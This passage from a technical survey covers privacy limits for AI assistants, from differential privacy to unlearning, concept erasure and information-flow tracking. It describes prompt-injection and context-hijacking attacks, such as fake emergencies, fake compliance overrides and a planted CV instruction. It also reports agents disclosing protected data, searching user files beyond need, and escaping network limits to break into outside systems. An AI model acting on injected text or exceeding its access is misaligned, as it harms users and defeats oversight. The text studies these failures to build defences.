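Dalenius's condition is an appealing way to write a release limit, but no useful system can satisfy it against every observer. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, introduce their proof with an example about the radio presenter Terry Gross. Suppose that her exact height is secret and that a database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities. Someone who hears that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman learns little from that alone, but can use the database to work out her height, even if she isn't in it.

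The general proof shows how to construct such a hint for almost any secret. It assumes that the system is useful, meaning that people can learn answers from it that they could not have predicted.

1. Someone who knows all the data works out the answers that the system will give.
2. They turn those answers into a string of nearly random bits, *r*, as long as the secret, *y*. The recipe for doing this can be public.
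3. They compare *y* and *r* bit by bit and write 0 where the two agree and 1 where they differ. The result, *y* ⊕ *r*, is the hint.
4. They give the observer the hint and the recipe. To someone who doesn't know *r*, the hint looks like random noise. It is effectively a message encrypted with a one-time pad, a random key that nobody uses twice.
5. The observer now uses the system in the ordinary way, learns the answers, recomputes *r* and recovers the secret.

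In a one-bit version, Ruth's manager thinks there is a 10% chance that she is ill. The manager also thinks the assistant is equally likely to book her on the morning or the afternoon flight, regardless of her health. A colleague who knows both facts remarks that Ruth is ill if and only if she is on the morning flight. The remark leaves the manager's estimate at 10%. Then the itinerary arrives with a morning flight, and the manager is certain that she is ill. Without the remark, the itinerary would also have left the estimate at 10%.

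Adding noise to the answers doesn't prevent this. Dwork and Naor show that the hint can include a kind of error correction, which lets the observer recover the secret even from approximate answers. Datta and colleagues give a shorter proof of a weaker result. Their hint would be "either Ruth is not on the morning flight, or she is ill". This hint alone raises the manager's estimate that she is ill to about 18%, and the manager becomes certain on learning that she is on the morning flight.

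Remarks like these may seem unrealistic, and Dwork and Naor agree that the adversary in their proof is "arguably contrived". They don't conclude that people should give up on limiting disclosure. In their view, the obstacle is that the system has to be useful. Encryption can meet a similar standard because the intended reader has a key that the eavesdropper lacks. Here, the person who is supposed to learn from the system is also the one who might learn too much, so a key can't separate them.

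Ordinary hints are also easy to find. The manager who went from 10% to 57% needed only two rates that a medical textbook might contain and that anyone with a chatbot can look up. So the result rules out a promise that nobody, whatever they already know, will learn anything about Ruth's health. The company could still promise that an observer who knows certain things will learn at most a certain amount. It would have to write down what it assumes managers, hotels and travel agents know, and the promise would be reliable only if those assumptions were correct.

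### Differential privacy

Dwork's *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* starts from the observation that people usually associate a loss of privacy with a failure to control access to information, its flow or its purpose. Publishing statistics can harm privacy even if all three controls work perfectly. Since no useful statistic can guarantee that readers learn nothing about a person, Dwork and others proposed *differential privacy*, which limits how much difference that person's own data makes to the published result.

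The definition compares two data sets, D₁ and D₂, that are identical except that one of them includes an extra person. A randomised procedure *K* has ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S].

Dwork and Naor illustrate the promise with an insurer that consults a database before deciding whether to cover Terry Gross. Suppose that ε is 0.1, so that e^ε is about 1.105. If the insurer would have had a 20% chance of refusing her without her data in the database, it will have at most about a 22% chance of refusing her with it. The insurer may still find out something damaging about her, but it would almost certainly have found it out even if she had withheld her data.

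The protection weakens for groups. If ten people's data goes in together, the permitted factor is e^(10ε), about 2.7 in this example. This is intentional, because a statistical database is meant to reveal facts about large groups.

Datta and colleagues show that differential privacy is the approximate form of noninterference, applied to each person's record in turn. It therefore has the same limitation. A hospital could study a thousand patients, not including Ruth, and fully satisfy differential privacy when it publishes that 60% of people with her condition show a certain pattern of purchases. Her manager could then apply that figure to her taxi receipts, and the hospital would have broken no promise to anyone.

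Differential privacy limits what an observer can infer about a person if the observer regards everyone's records as independent. But records are often not independent, since relatives share genes and colleagues who travel together share flights. Other people's records can therefore reveal a lot about someone whose own record has almost no effect on the output.

Differential privacy could suit a company's yearly report on how many employees travel and when, but not Ruth's itinerary. With ε at 0.1, each possible itinerary would have to be almost as likely with her real calendar as with a stranger's, so the assistant could not plan around her afternoons. Her itinerary has to depend heavily on her data, and the question is what else it reveals.

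### A bound over many interactions

An assistant also talks to the same people again and again, and small amounts of leakage can add up. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, define a limit that covers a whole series of exchanges. They were concerned with chatbots that give away dangerous knowledge, but the definition applies just as well to a private fact. It starts with a question, such as whether Ruth is ill, and a set *A* of answers that the observer should not reach. Let *p(a)* be the observer's belief in an answer *a* beforehand, and *p(a | h)* the belief after seeing *h*, the record of *k* exchanges. The leakage from that record is

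L(h) = Σ p(a | h) × log [ p(a | h) / p(a) ], summed over the answers a in A.

The *expected* leakage is the average of L(h) over the records the system might produce. Unlike mutual information, it counts only the forbidden answers. A reply that convinces the manager that Ruth is healthy would score high on mutual information, but it is not a failure here. The formula also gives more weight to beliefs that become strong. A rise from 10% to 90% counts a hundred times as much as one from 0.1% to 0.9%, although both are ninefold. In the purchase example, a message that reveals the pattern leaks 0.57 × log₂ 5.7, or about 1.44 bits.

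A system meets the (k, ε) condition if its expected leakage stays at or below ε for every observer in an assumed set and every choice of *k* questions. Checking every combination of questions quickly becomes impractical, so Glukhov and colleagues prove a bound based on single exchanges. If each exchange on its own leaks at most ε, then *k* of them leak at most

kε + a term for the statistical dependence between the answers.

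The extra term is zero if the answers are independent given the observer's starting belief. Otherwise, the answers may reveal more together than the sum of their separate totals.

One very crude mechanism satisfies the per-exchange limit by returning the real reply with probability *t* and an empty one otherwise, where *t* is ε divided by the largest expected leakage that any single question could cause. Because *t* is the same for every question, an empty reply reveals nothing. Suppose the company allows 1 bit of leakage over 20 exchanges, or 0.05 bits each, and the worst question would leak 1.44 bits by revealing the purchase pattern. Ignoring the extra term, *t* is 0.05 / 1.44, or about 3.5%. The assistant would answer roughly one message in 29, and its usefulness would fall by the same proportion. And because the limit applies to an average, a real reply could still raise the manager's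 estimate from 10% to 57%.

Better mechanisms surely exist, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that all of them face some trade-off. An honest user can learn at most ε from a reply, plus an allowance for how far the user's question differs from the forbidden one, plus whatever the reply reveals in favour of permitted answers. Someone who asks about visa rules for Singapore need not lose much. A travel clerk who asks which afternoons Ruth is free, and why the pattern never changes, is asking nearly the forbidden question and can't learn much more than the manager is allowed to.

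The limit also depends on which observers the designer includes. A manager who has heard the colleague's remark about the morning flight would learn 3.3 bits from the itinerary alone. If the designer includes every such person, the system can say almost nothing, as one would expect from Dwork and Naor's result, but the limit doesn't apply to anyone the designer leaves out.

Even for an observer inside the set, a limit on leakage restricts the change in belief but not the final belief. A manager who has noticed that Ruth leaves early three days a week might already put the chance of illness at 30%. If the purchase pattern is as informative as before, it raises that estimate to 84%. By the formula, this leaks 1.24 bits, less than the 1.44 bits for the manager who started at 10% and ended at 57%. The company could instead cap the final belief, for instance at 50%, but an observant manager's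 estimate might exceed the cap before the assistant has sent anything.

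## Choosing where to enforce the limit

A formal condition says what should hold, but a designer still has to decide which part of the system will make it hold. Ruth's employer could withhold data from the assistant, alter the model, give it instructions, or surround it with code that checks what goes in and out. These options suit different rules:

| Method | Do not read | Do not derive | Do not use | Do not release |
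|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold data | Yes | Only if the remaining data doesn't support the conclusion | Same condition | Same condition |
| Change the model | No | Aims at this, but unreliably | In narrow cases | Indirectly |
| Instruct the model | Unreliably | Unreliably, and hard to check | Unreliably | Unreliably |
| Check from outside | Yes | No | Partly, by controlling what reaches the decision | Yes, for data the code can trace or recognise |

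### Withholding the data

*Data minimisation* means giving a system only the data its task requires. A model can't leak a file it never received, so this is the most dependable of the four methods when feasible. However, it is hard to work out what a task requires when the user describes it in ordinary language.

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) gives that job to a second language model. The design is meant to prevent "context hijacking", in which an outsider persuades an agent that the circumstances justify revealing more. In the paper's example, a restaurant taking a booking claims that aliens are invading and that the agent must reveal the user's age to save Earth. In tests with invented users, a single such message reduced the share of private data protected by a Gemini Ultra agent from 94% to 45%. AirGapAgent divides the work as follows.

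1. The user states the task.
2. A "minimiser" model looks at the task and all the user's data, and selects the relevant items. The outsider hasn't said anything yet, so it can't influence the selection.
3. Another model talks to the outsider, with access only to the selected items.
4. If the outsider asks for anything else, the system can refer the request to the user.

An attacker may still fool the model in step 3, but can extract only what the minimiser selected. Under the same attack, this design protected 97% of the private data.

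The minimiser reads everything, so the "do not read" rule applies only to the second model. The test data also came in labelled fields such as "medications". Ruth's calendar has no labels, so a minimiser would have to guess at her illness to hide it. For booking flights, the company could pass on only the hours when she is unavailable on the travel dates. That reveals at most one blocked afternoon on a two-day trip, but six over two weeks in Singapore, which is enough to show the pattern again.

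Newer systems apply minimisation while the agent works. *Minim* (2026) scores each element of a web page for sensitivity and for relevance to the task, then shows it to the agent, hides its value or removes it. In tests it kept about 12% of elements and cut the exposure of irrelevant material by 89.9%. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists problems that are still unsolved, including deciding what a task requires, keeping unnecessary information out of the model's context, and limiting tool permissions before anyone knows what the task will involve.

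Minimisation also fails if the agent can fetch the withheld data. In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave web agents a summary that contained nearly everything they needed to fill in a form but lacked a required detail, such as an order number. Many agents searched the user's account or files for it, came across unrelated sensitive details, and entered some of those in optional fields that the website described as helpful. The website contained no hidden instructions. Completed runs averaged about 37% on a scale where 100% means disclosing every sensitive category in the scenario. When the summary was complete and the website didn't encourage extra disclosure, the agents made no unauthorised disclosures. A company that gives its assistant a short summary of a mailbox should therefore also block the assistant's access to the mailbox.

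### Removing facts from the model

*Machine unlearning* modifies a trained model so that it stops producing particular facts. The simplest technique, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse, adjusting the model's weights to make the correct answer less likely.

A model that no longer recalls a fact may still be able to infer it. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls unlearning "superficial" if the fact still follows from what the model retains, and "deep" if it doesn't. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, give the example of a model that has unlearned that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but retains the facts about who their parents are.

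Their remedy treats the model's knowledge as a network of facts. It searches for chains of facts that lead to the target and discards any that don't really support it. It then looks for the cheapest set of facts whose removal would break every remaining chain, known as a *minimum cut*. The cost of removing a fact is the model's confidence in it. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing 100 Harry Potter facts from each of two recent open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. With one common training method, Gemma gave these results:

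| Facts removed | Weakening of the chains (1 = complete) | Share of nearby questions answered as before |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Target and all supporting facts found | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.583 | 0.844 |

Removing every supporting fact worked, but it severely damaged the model's knowledge of the surrounding subject. With two other training methods, it also reduced Gemma's score on a reasoning test to zero. The minimum cut did better on Qwen, with scores between 0.88 and 0.94, but the average fell from 0.99 to 0.73 as the number of targets rose from 50 to 200. The search can also miss chains, which may then remain usable.

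Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested six unlearning methods on three somewhat older models, using questions that required different kinds of reasoning to reach the removed facts. One method reduced a model's accuracy by 63.5% on questions that followed a simple chain of facts, but by only 27.6% when the model had to reason backwards from a false consequence. Storing the model's weights at lower precision, a routine way to make models cheaper to run, also brought back forgotten answers. For the two most familiar methods, it restored between 78% and 89% of them. No method managed all three of forgetting thoroughly, resisting recovery and keeping reasoning intact. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) had already found that evaluations often greatly overstate how well unlearning works because they don't account for related knowledge.

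Unlearning is a poor fit for Ruth's case because the model infers her diagnosis and has not memorized it. The company would have to remove the medical facts behind the inference one by one. That would make the assistant worse at helping Ruth find a clinic, and an assistant with web access could look the facts up again. Unlearning makes more sense for someone whose illness appeared in the training data, perhaps in a news story.

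### Erasing a concept from internal representations

Concept erasure comes closer to enforcing a derivation limit on new data. It alters a model's *internal representations*, the lists of numbers the model computes between input and answer. Researchers collect representations of labelled examples, measure how the numbers vary with a concept such as illness, and remove that variation.

*LEACE* (2023) does this with the smallest change that leaves no correlation between the concept and any of the numbers. It is easiest to follow in the version that uses each person's true label. For a yes-or-no concept, its formula simplifies to

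x′ = x − (μ₁ − μ₀)(z − p).

Here *x* is the original representation, *x′* is the altered one, and *z* is 1 for someone who is ill and 0 otherwise. *p* is the proportion of people who are ill, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the average representations of people who are ill and people who aren't. Suppose 10% of people are ill, and one of the numbers in the representation averages 7 for them and 2 for everyone else. The formula subtracts 4.5 from that number for each ill person and adds 0.5 for everyone else, so both groups now average 2.5. The standard version doesn't require labels for new people. It uses labelled examples to find the directions in the representation that correlate with illness, then removes the components along those directions from every new representation.

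After LEACE is applied, no weighted sum of the numbers in a representation correlates with the concept, but other calculations may still reveal it. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and that the two match for ill people and differ for healthy people. Each number averages zero in both groups, so LEACE changes nothing, and multiplying the two numbers still gives 1 for every ill person and −1 for every healthy person.

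In practice, a nonlinear probe (a small model trained to read a concept from representations) can readily recover an attribute after linear erasure, according to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026). Stronger methods exist, but they leave it unclear whether the attribute is gone or just harder to find. The paper proposes a method with mathematical guarantees that hold only under stated assumptions about the population.

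Stronger erasure also removes more of the other information in a representation. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), the concept became harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions of the representation. Correlated attributes make the trade-off worse. *MANCE* (2026) tests erasing "male" from data where its correlation with wearing lipstick is about 0.80 in magnitude. An eraser that removes every clue to one attribute will damage information about the other. Likewise, Ruth's illness correlates with the hours when she can't fly, and the assistant needs to know those hours.

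Another obstacle in an agent is that the calendar remains in the input, so later stages of the model's processing may be able to infer the concept again even if an eraser removes it at an earlier stage. Erasure seems better suited to a narrow use limit, such as one on a separate program that ranks engineers for a job from fixed representations of their records. That setup is closer to the published tests, one of which involves predicting people's professions after erasing gender.

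### Instructing the model

Writing a rule into the prompt takes almost no effort, and the rule can be as vague or as subtle as the company likes. It can cover all four limits and include exceptions for emergencies, but the model may not follow it.

In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to prepare a neutral product offer for an invented customer. The agents could see the customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, but the test's policy prohibited passing these on. Most sessions also included an untrusted memo asking for some or all of these details, and the strongest version was presented as an override from a compliance manager. The researchers ran 120 sessions with five DeepSeek and Claude models and counted a leak whenever the agent's tool call contained an exact copy of a protected value.

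The agents leaked in 20 of 30 sessions with no visible rule and in 40 of 90 with one. The rate was 60.0% when the rule asked them to minimise data, 46.7% when it named the four prohibited fields, and 26.7% when it also said that the prohibition took precedence over any memo. Under this strictest rule, the two DeepSeek models never leaked, but the three Claude models leaked in 8 of 18 sessions, which shows that the same wording can prevent leaks in some models but not others. The results are weak evidence about which company's models are safer, because the sample is small, it covers a single task, and the models are older than the best ones of late 2026.

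Counting only exact copies may understate the problem, since an agent that wrote "high earner" instead of the income bracket would not count as leaking. Leaks are also hard to spot from the agents' accompanying text. The DeepSeek models leaked in a total of 26 sessions and never described what they were doing as an exception to the rule. A separate experiment, covered later, showed that stricter wording can increase hidden leakage.

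Dong and colleagues also tested a use limit by changing only the customer's income and checking whether the offer changed. When the rule prohibited using income, two DeepSeek models chose the standard product tier in all 60 calls. They matched the tier to income in all 30 calls when the rule permitted it. The instruction apparently worked, but the test covered one simple decision by two models.

Strict instructions can also make an agent less useful. When Cheong and colleagues told their web agents which sources they could open and which fields they could submit, the agents disclosed less but completed only about 30% of tasks. Some filled required fields with "N/A", which the forms rejected.

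### Checking data and actions from outside

The fourth option is to enforce the limit with code outside the model, so that enforcement doesn't depend on the model's compliance. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that designers should treat the model as untrusted, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. The outside code, called a *reference monitor*, checks every action against a fixed policy before it happens. If the model tries to send Ruth's calendar to the travel agency, the monitor blocks the message unless the policy allows it.

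A language model could interpret a rule about health, but Bagdasarian and colleagues explain why using one as the checker is risky if it makes its decision inside a conversation with an adversary. Ruth's health information is appropriate to share with a clinic, so an attacker who passes for a clinic can get it without making the model break its rule. The attacker also writes part of the text that the model uses to judge the situation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that a model has no precise specification, so nobody can prove that it will apply a policy consistently. Attackers can also craft inputs that get past both an agent and the model guarding it.

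An objection to enforcing limits with ordinary code is that it can't judge meaning. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that whether something is "sensitive" or "harmful" depends on context in ways that formal policy languages can't express. Such words must be translated into exact rules, and existing systems usually have a language model do this without verifying the result. This brings back some of the model's unreliability, though the translation can at least happen before an attacker is involved.

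Dong and colleagues built a monitor that shows the difficulty. It searches each proposed tool call for protected values and for derived values registered in advance. For example, if the company registers that an income of $175,000 leads to a "premium" offer, the monitor can block the word "premium" where the policy forbids using income. In a small check, it blocked all 21 prohibited calls and allowed all three permitted ones. But it doesn't recognise paraphrases or unregistered conclusions. For Ruth, the company could register "dialysis" and "kidney failure", but would probably not think to register "needs to be near a hospital three times a week".

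A compromise is to have a model outside the conversation answer a narrower question. Cheong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compare each completed form with the user's summary and clear any optional field containing information not in the summary. This cut their measure of excessive disclosure about the user from 32.4% to 1.2% without reducing task success. The check left required fields alone, and one agent put an employer's name and a job title in one of them. Since the website's operator decides which fields are required, a hostile operator could presumably get around the check by making more fields required. The check also treats anything derivable from the summary as authorised. That works for copied data, but a diagnosis inferred from permitted travel dates might pass.

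Outside checks can also fail because the code enforces less than the policy requires. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a policy that lets an agent send one summary to one person. If the system converts this into a general permission to send email, the mail service can check the permission correctly and still deliver the wrong text to the wrong recipient.

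The monitor must cover indirect routes too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions by using a shared service for downloading software packages. The agents then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper takes this as evidence of incomplete checking, not of a flaw in the general approach, but admits that complete checking is difficult to build. For Ruth's assistant, the indirect routes include saved notes, logs and calendar invitations.

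In Ruth's case, the company could combine these methods. It could give the flight-booking step only her unavailable hours, use outside code to restrict who receives anything based on her calendar, and rely on instructions for judgements about wording. The outside code could enforce much of the release limit without medical knowledge, but only if it could identify which messages were based on the calendar. Identifying them is hard once a language model has read the calendar along with everything else.

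## Tracking restricted data through a language model

Taint tracking is the usual way to find out which outputs depend on restricted data. It carries labels from a program's inputs to everything the program computes from them. This works well on ordinary software, but it tends to mark everything a language model produces as restricted. Since 2024, researchers have tried several ways to avoid this.

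### The lattice and the join rule

Dorothy Denning set out the theory in 1976. It uses a set of labels, an order and a rule for combining labels. The order, "may flow to", lets information move from one label to any label that is at least as restrictive. For example, public data may flow into a secret file, but not vice versa. Anything computed from two inputs takes the *join* of their labels, which is the least restrictive label that both may flow to. Every pair of labels must have a join and a *meet*, the most restrictive label that may flow to both. Such an ordered set is a *lattice*.

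The reader sets on Ruth's calendar and purchases are labels of this kind, and their join is the intersection, as in Costa and colleagues' model. Suppose that A, B and C may read one source, while B, C and D may read another. A text drawn from both may go only to

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

A may not read the second source and D may not read the first, so either of them could learn something from the text that they aren't allowed to know. The label {B} would also be safe, but it would exclude C unnecessarily. If the text later draws on a third source that only A and D may read, the intersection is empty and nobody may read the result.

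In an ordinary program, a tracker can apply the join rule line by line. If a line adds a salary to a bonus, the total takes the join of their labels. Branches are harder to track. Suppose a public variable *x* starts as "no", and the program changes it to "yes" if Ruth's diagnosis field is filled in. The change reveals that the field is filled in, even though no line copies the field into *x*. Austin and Flanagan explain in *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* why relabelling *x* as private when it changes isn't enough. If the field is empty, *x* never changes and keeps its public label, so anyone who reads "no" learns that the field is empty. One fix is to stop the program whenever it tries to change a public variable because of a private one.

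A compiler can also check a program before it runs. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (1977) presents an analysis that can prove a program's public results never depend on confidential input.

### Why a language model taints everything

These techniques rely on code that shows what each value depends on, and a language model has no such code. It splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes each output token from all the tokens before it, including those it has just written. Any input token may influence any output token, and the amount of influence depends on billions of learned weights. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GIF* that a standard of zero influence is too strong for such systems, because any analysis that enforces it either restricts far too much or takes too long to run. The only simple rule that catches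 every dependency gives every output the join of all the labels in the context.

This rule leads to *label creep*, the build-up of restrictive labels until an agent may do almost nothing. It takes only five steps when Ruth asks the assistant to book her trip to Lyon:

| Step | What happens | Who may read the new item | Who may read what the assistant writes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ruth asks for the trip | Ruth, manager, travel desk, finance, hotel | Ruth, manager, travel desk, finance, hotel |
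| 2 | The assistant reads her calendar | Ruth, manager, travel desk | Ruth, manager, travel desk |
| 3 | It checks her purchases for her usual airline | Ruth, finance, travel desk | Ruth, travel desk |
| 4 | It searches her mailbox for a loyalty number | Ruth | Ruth |
| 5 | It tries to message the travel desk | None | Ruth, so the system blocks the message |

The message is blocked even if it says only "Please book the 9:40 flight on Tuesday". Reading something less sensitive doesn't lift the restriction, because each join leaves the set of permitted readers the same or makes it smaller. If the assistant saves a note about the trip, only Ruth may read the note, and if the assistant opens it next month to plan another trip, that work will be restricted from the start.

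The company could have someone authorise each release, or keep the data in variables hidden from the model, as Costa and colleagues do. Other researchers have looked for evidence that would justify giving an output a less restrictive label.

### Regenerating the answer without the restricted data

The assistant may have read Ruth's mailbox without needing anything from it. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to search for such cases.

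1. The model answers as usual, using every document in its context.
2. The system tries a less restrictive label. It sets aside the documents that the label rules out and measures how well the model would have predicted the same answer from the rest. The measure is *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each point.
3. If perplexity rises by no more than a chosen tolerance, the label is a candidate, and the search continues towards labels that are less restrictive still.
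4. The system picks one of the least restrictive candidates and runs the model again, with only the documents that label allows.
5. It discards the original answer and returns the new one with the new label.

The search may end with several candidates. Answering one test question requires the social security numbers and birth dates of two people. Document A contains the first person's details. Document D contains all of the second person's details, which are also split between documents B and C. The model can answer from A and D or from A, B and C. Neither combination has a less restrictive label than the other, so the application has to choose between them.

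The guarantee comes from the second run, which leaves the discarded documents out of the model's input. The new text therefore can't draw on them, even if an injected instruction has manipulated the search. This holds however the model behaves, provided the original labels are correct. If the search wrongly drops a document, the answer may get worse, but its label will still be correct.

However, the system chooses the label after looking at all the data. Suppose it can drop the mailbox from the label for most employees but not for Ruth, because her email affects her itinerary. If the travel desk then receives messages about everyone but her, the missing message is a clue that her email mattered. A run stopped by a monitor can leak information in the same way. Kozyri, Schneider and colleagues, in *Beyond Labels*, assume that an attacker can observe changes to labels as well as blocked runs,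 so the labels must themselves be labelled. Siddiqui and colleagues' guarantee covers only the regenerated text, not what the choice of label reveals.

The tests used Llama 2 models, which are now very old. On questions with 14 documents and 16,384 possible labels, the search found exactly the right set of labels 86% of the time. Asking the larger model which documents it had used gave the right set only 13% of the time. On a set of news articles, 647 of 3,465 questions allowed a less restrictive label, and the search found it for 57% of these with the smaller model and 39% with the larger one. In 20 short agent conversations, it found the better label in 17 with the smaller model and 19 with the larger one.

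With only two levels of secrecy, the method needs few extra runs. If every document has its own set of readers, the number of extra runs can grow exponentially with the number of documents. But Siddiqui and colleagues point out that the search is unnecessary when the required output label is known in advance. If the message is for the travel desk, for example, the system can give the model the calendar and purchases and leave out the mailbox.

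### Screening the history before each action

An agent takes many actions in a row, so a compute-heavy search before each one is undesirable. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces each search with a single prediction of what the next action will depend on.

1. A screener reads the labelled history and picks out the passages relevant to the next action.
2. The system joins the labels of those passages.
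3. It blanks out every passage whose label may not flow to the joined label.
4. The agent chooses its next tool call from what is left.
5. The system compares the joined label with the policy for that tool, and asks the user for approval if the policy doesn't allow the call.
6. The tool's result enters the history with the join of its own label and the current one.

Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a second language model that lists the relevant passages. The other uses *attention*, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when computing a new one. This screener runs a small open model over the text and uses that model's attention to estimate how much harder each output token would be to predict without each input token. A small neural network then selects the relevant passages.

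As with regeneration, a screening mistake can't let a blanked-out passage shape the tool call. Zhong and colleagues argue this from the design, without a formal proof. If the screener picks too many passages, the user has to answer unnecessary questions, and if it picks too few, the agent may lack data it needs. The argument holds only if every tool respects the labels. In their example, one tool can send private data in a message and another returns sent messages labelled as public, so an agent with both could get private data relabelled as public by messaging its own user. The screener also sees the whole history, so its choices can reveal something about that history, just as the choice of label can in Siddiqui and colleagues' method.

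On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated prompt injection attacks, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. It did not track one possible injection because the injection was in text labelled as the user's own. Without attacks, task completion fell by 10% with the language-model screener and 7.4% with the attention-based one. The 7.4% figure may be too low, since the researchers trained that screener on cases from AgentDojo.

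The Slack tasks were affected most, with completion rates of 22% and 33%. These tasks often require the agent to read an untrusted website and act on what it finds. In such cases the agent's action does depend on the website, so even a perfect screener has to report the dependence. The test also skipped blocked calls, some of which a real user could have approved.

The evidence on privacy comes from only 37 invented tasks involving shopping, payments and flights. Asking the user about every tool call led to unnecessary questions in 11 of them. The language-model screener reduced this to three and the attention-based one to six, but each failed to ask in four cases where it should have. In a harder test, the system had to identify exactly which kinds of private data each call would reveal. One screener was right 70% of the time and the other 57%, no better than assuming that every call reveals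 everything. RTBAS also roughly doubled the time and cost of each task.

### Measuring influence with the Jacobian

Štorek and colleagues measure how much a document or passage matters, whereas Siddiqui's and Zhong's groups both end up deciding only whether it does. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. In their method, *Geometric Information Flow* (GIF), Štorek and colleagues imagine adding a small random disturbance *U* to the embeddings of one passage and leaving the rest of the input alone. The flow from the passage is the mutual information between *U* and the next output token *Y*, which is how much the token would reveal, on average, about the disturbance. If disturbing a line of Ruth's calendar doesn't change the probabilities of the next token at all, the flow is zero.

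Nobody can calculate this exactly for a large model, so Štorek and colleagues derive an approximate upper limit.

1. They take the *Jacobian*, *J*, a table showing how fast each number in the model's final internal state changes as each number in the passage's embeddings changes.
2. They multiply it by *W*, the matrix that converts the internal state into a score for every possible next token.
3. They weight the result by F = diag(p) − ppᵀ, where *p* lists the current probabilities of the possible tokens. This converts changes in scores into changes in probabilities. A change in the score of a token that the model would almost never choose counts for very little.
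4. They combine these into M = Jᵀ Wᵀ F W J. The eigenvalues of *M*, written λ₁, λ₂ and so on, measure how strongly the output reacts to disturbances in different directions.

If τ is the variance of the disturbance, the limit in bits is

GIF = ½ Σ log₂(1 + τλᵢ).

For example, if τ is 0.01 and the output reacts in only one direction, with λ = 300, the limit is ½ log₂ 4, or 1 bit. The main theorem is that

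I(U; Y) ≤ GIF + o(τ),

where the last term shrinks faster than τ as τ approaches zero. Štorek and colleagues proved this in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, on the assumption that the model responds almost linearly to small enough disturbances.

The theorem is correct, but it covers only one output token at a time and only disturbances far too small to turn one word into another. Suppose the model copies the word "dialysis" from an email and is almost certain of its choice. Slightly disturbing the word's embedding hardly changes the output, so the flow can be close to zero, even though replacing the word with "physiotherapy" would change the output completely. The bits also measure how much the output reveals about an imaginary disturbance, not how much a manager would learn about Ruth.

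In practice, GIF is mainly used to rank parts of the input by their influence. In one example, an agent screens applicants for a job that requires five years of experience with Python and machine learning. An unqualified applicant's CV contains an instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000, and the agent complies. GIF attributes 82 bits of flow to the injected instruction, 27 to the company's hiring criteria and 16 to the remaining text.

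Štorek and colleagues tested these rankings on six open models. They checked whether the most influential tokens came from injected or private passages more often in runs where the agent broke the rules than in runs where it didn't. On their scale, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The figures below are averages based on the 50 most influential tokens:

| Test set | GIF | Attention method based on RTBAS |
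|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (prompt injection) | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| MSB (prompt injection) | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| AgentDAM (privacy leaks) | 0.75 | 0.57 |

GIF is clearly better than the attention method, but much weaker on privacy than on prompt injection. An influential passage can be harmless. For example, a flight booking should depend on the calendar. The full system therefore highlights up to three influential passages and has a language model decide whether to allow the action. This worked about as well as, or better than, giving that model the whole transcript, and on the prompt injection tests it used as little as 27% of the tokens. But the final decision depends on the model's judgement, which the theorem doesn't cover.

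Computing a Jacobian requires the model's weights, which a company using a closed model doesn't have. Štorek and colleagues found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could stand in for one about 200 times larger with almost no loss of accuracy. This could make GIF practical for closed models, but the theorem would then apply to the small model, not the one writing the messages. Only the measurements support using the small model's rankings for the large one.

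### Where data came from and what follows from it

Even if these methods worked perfectly, labels would still not capture what an answer reveals. If Ruth's manager asks why she is taking such a late flight, the assistant could regenerate its answer from the calendar alone, which the manager is allowed to read, and still say that her blocked afternoons look like dialysis sessions. That conclusion combines the calendar with medical knowledge in the model's weights, which carry no label.

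Under the join rule, anyone who may read the sources may also read whatever follows from them. This is reasonable when a program adds up figures that the reader could have added up, but less so when a model draws a conclusion that the reader would never have noticed. The company could label the calendar as readable only by Ruth, but then the assistant could write to nobody else after step 2 of the Lyon booking.

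Limiting the amount of information wouldn't solve this either, even with a perfect way to measure it. Whether Ruth is ill is a yes-or-no question, so the answer carries at most one bit. To book her flights, the assistant needs to know which of ten afternoons she can travel on, which may take up to ten bits. A limit low enough to keep out the diagnosis would also keep out the information needed to book the flights.

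## Agent designs that keep restricted data away from decisions

In the Lyon booking, the assistant searched Ruth's mailbox for a loyalty number, and the restriction on her email then spread to everything the assistant wrote. A designer can avoid this by dividing the work between two language models. One, the planner, chooses the tool calls but never reads the mailbox. The other, which is isolated, reads the mailbox and returns what the task needs. Ordinary code stores the result in a variable, and the planner receives only the variable's name.

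### The two-model pattern

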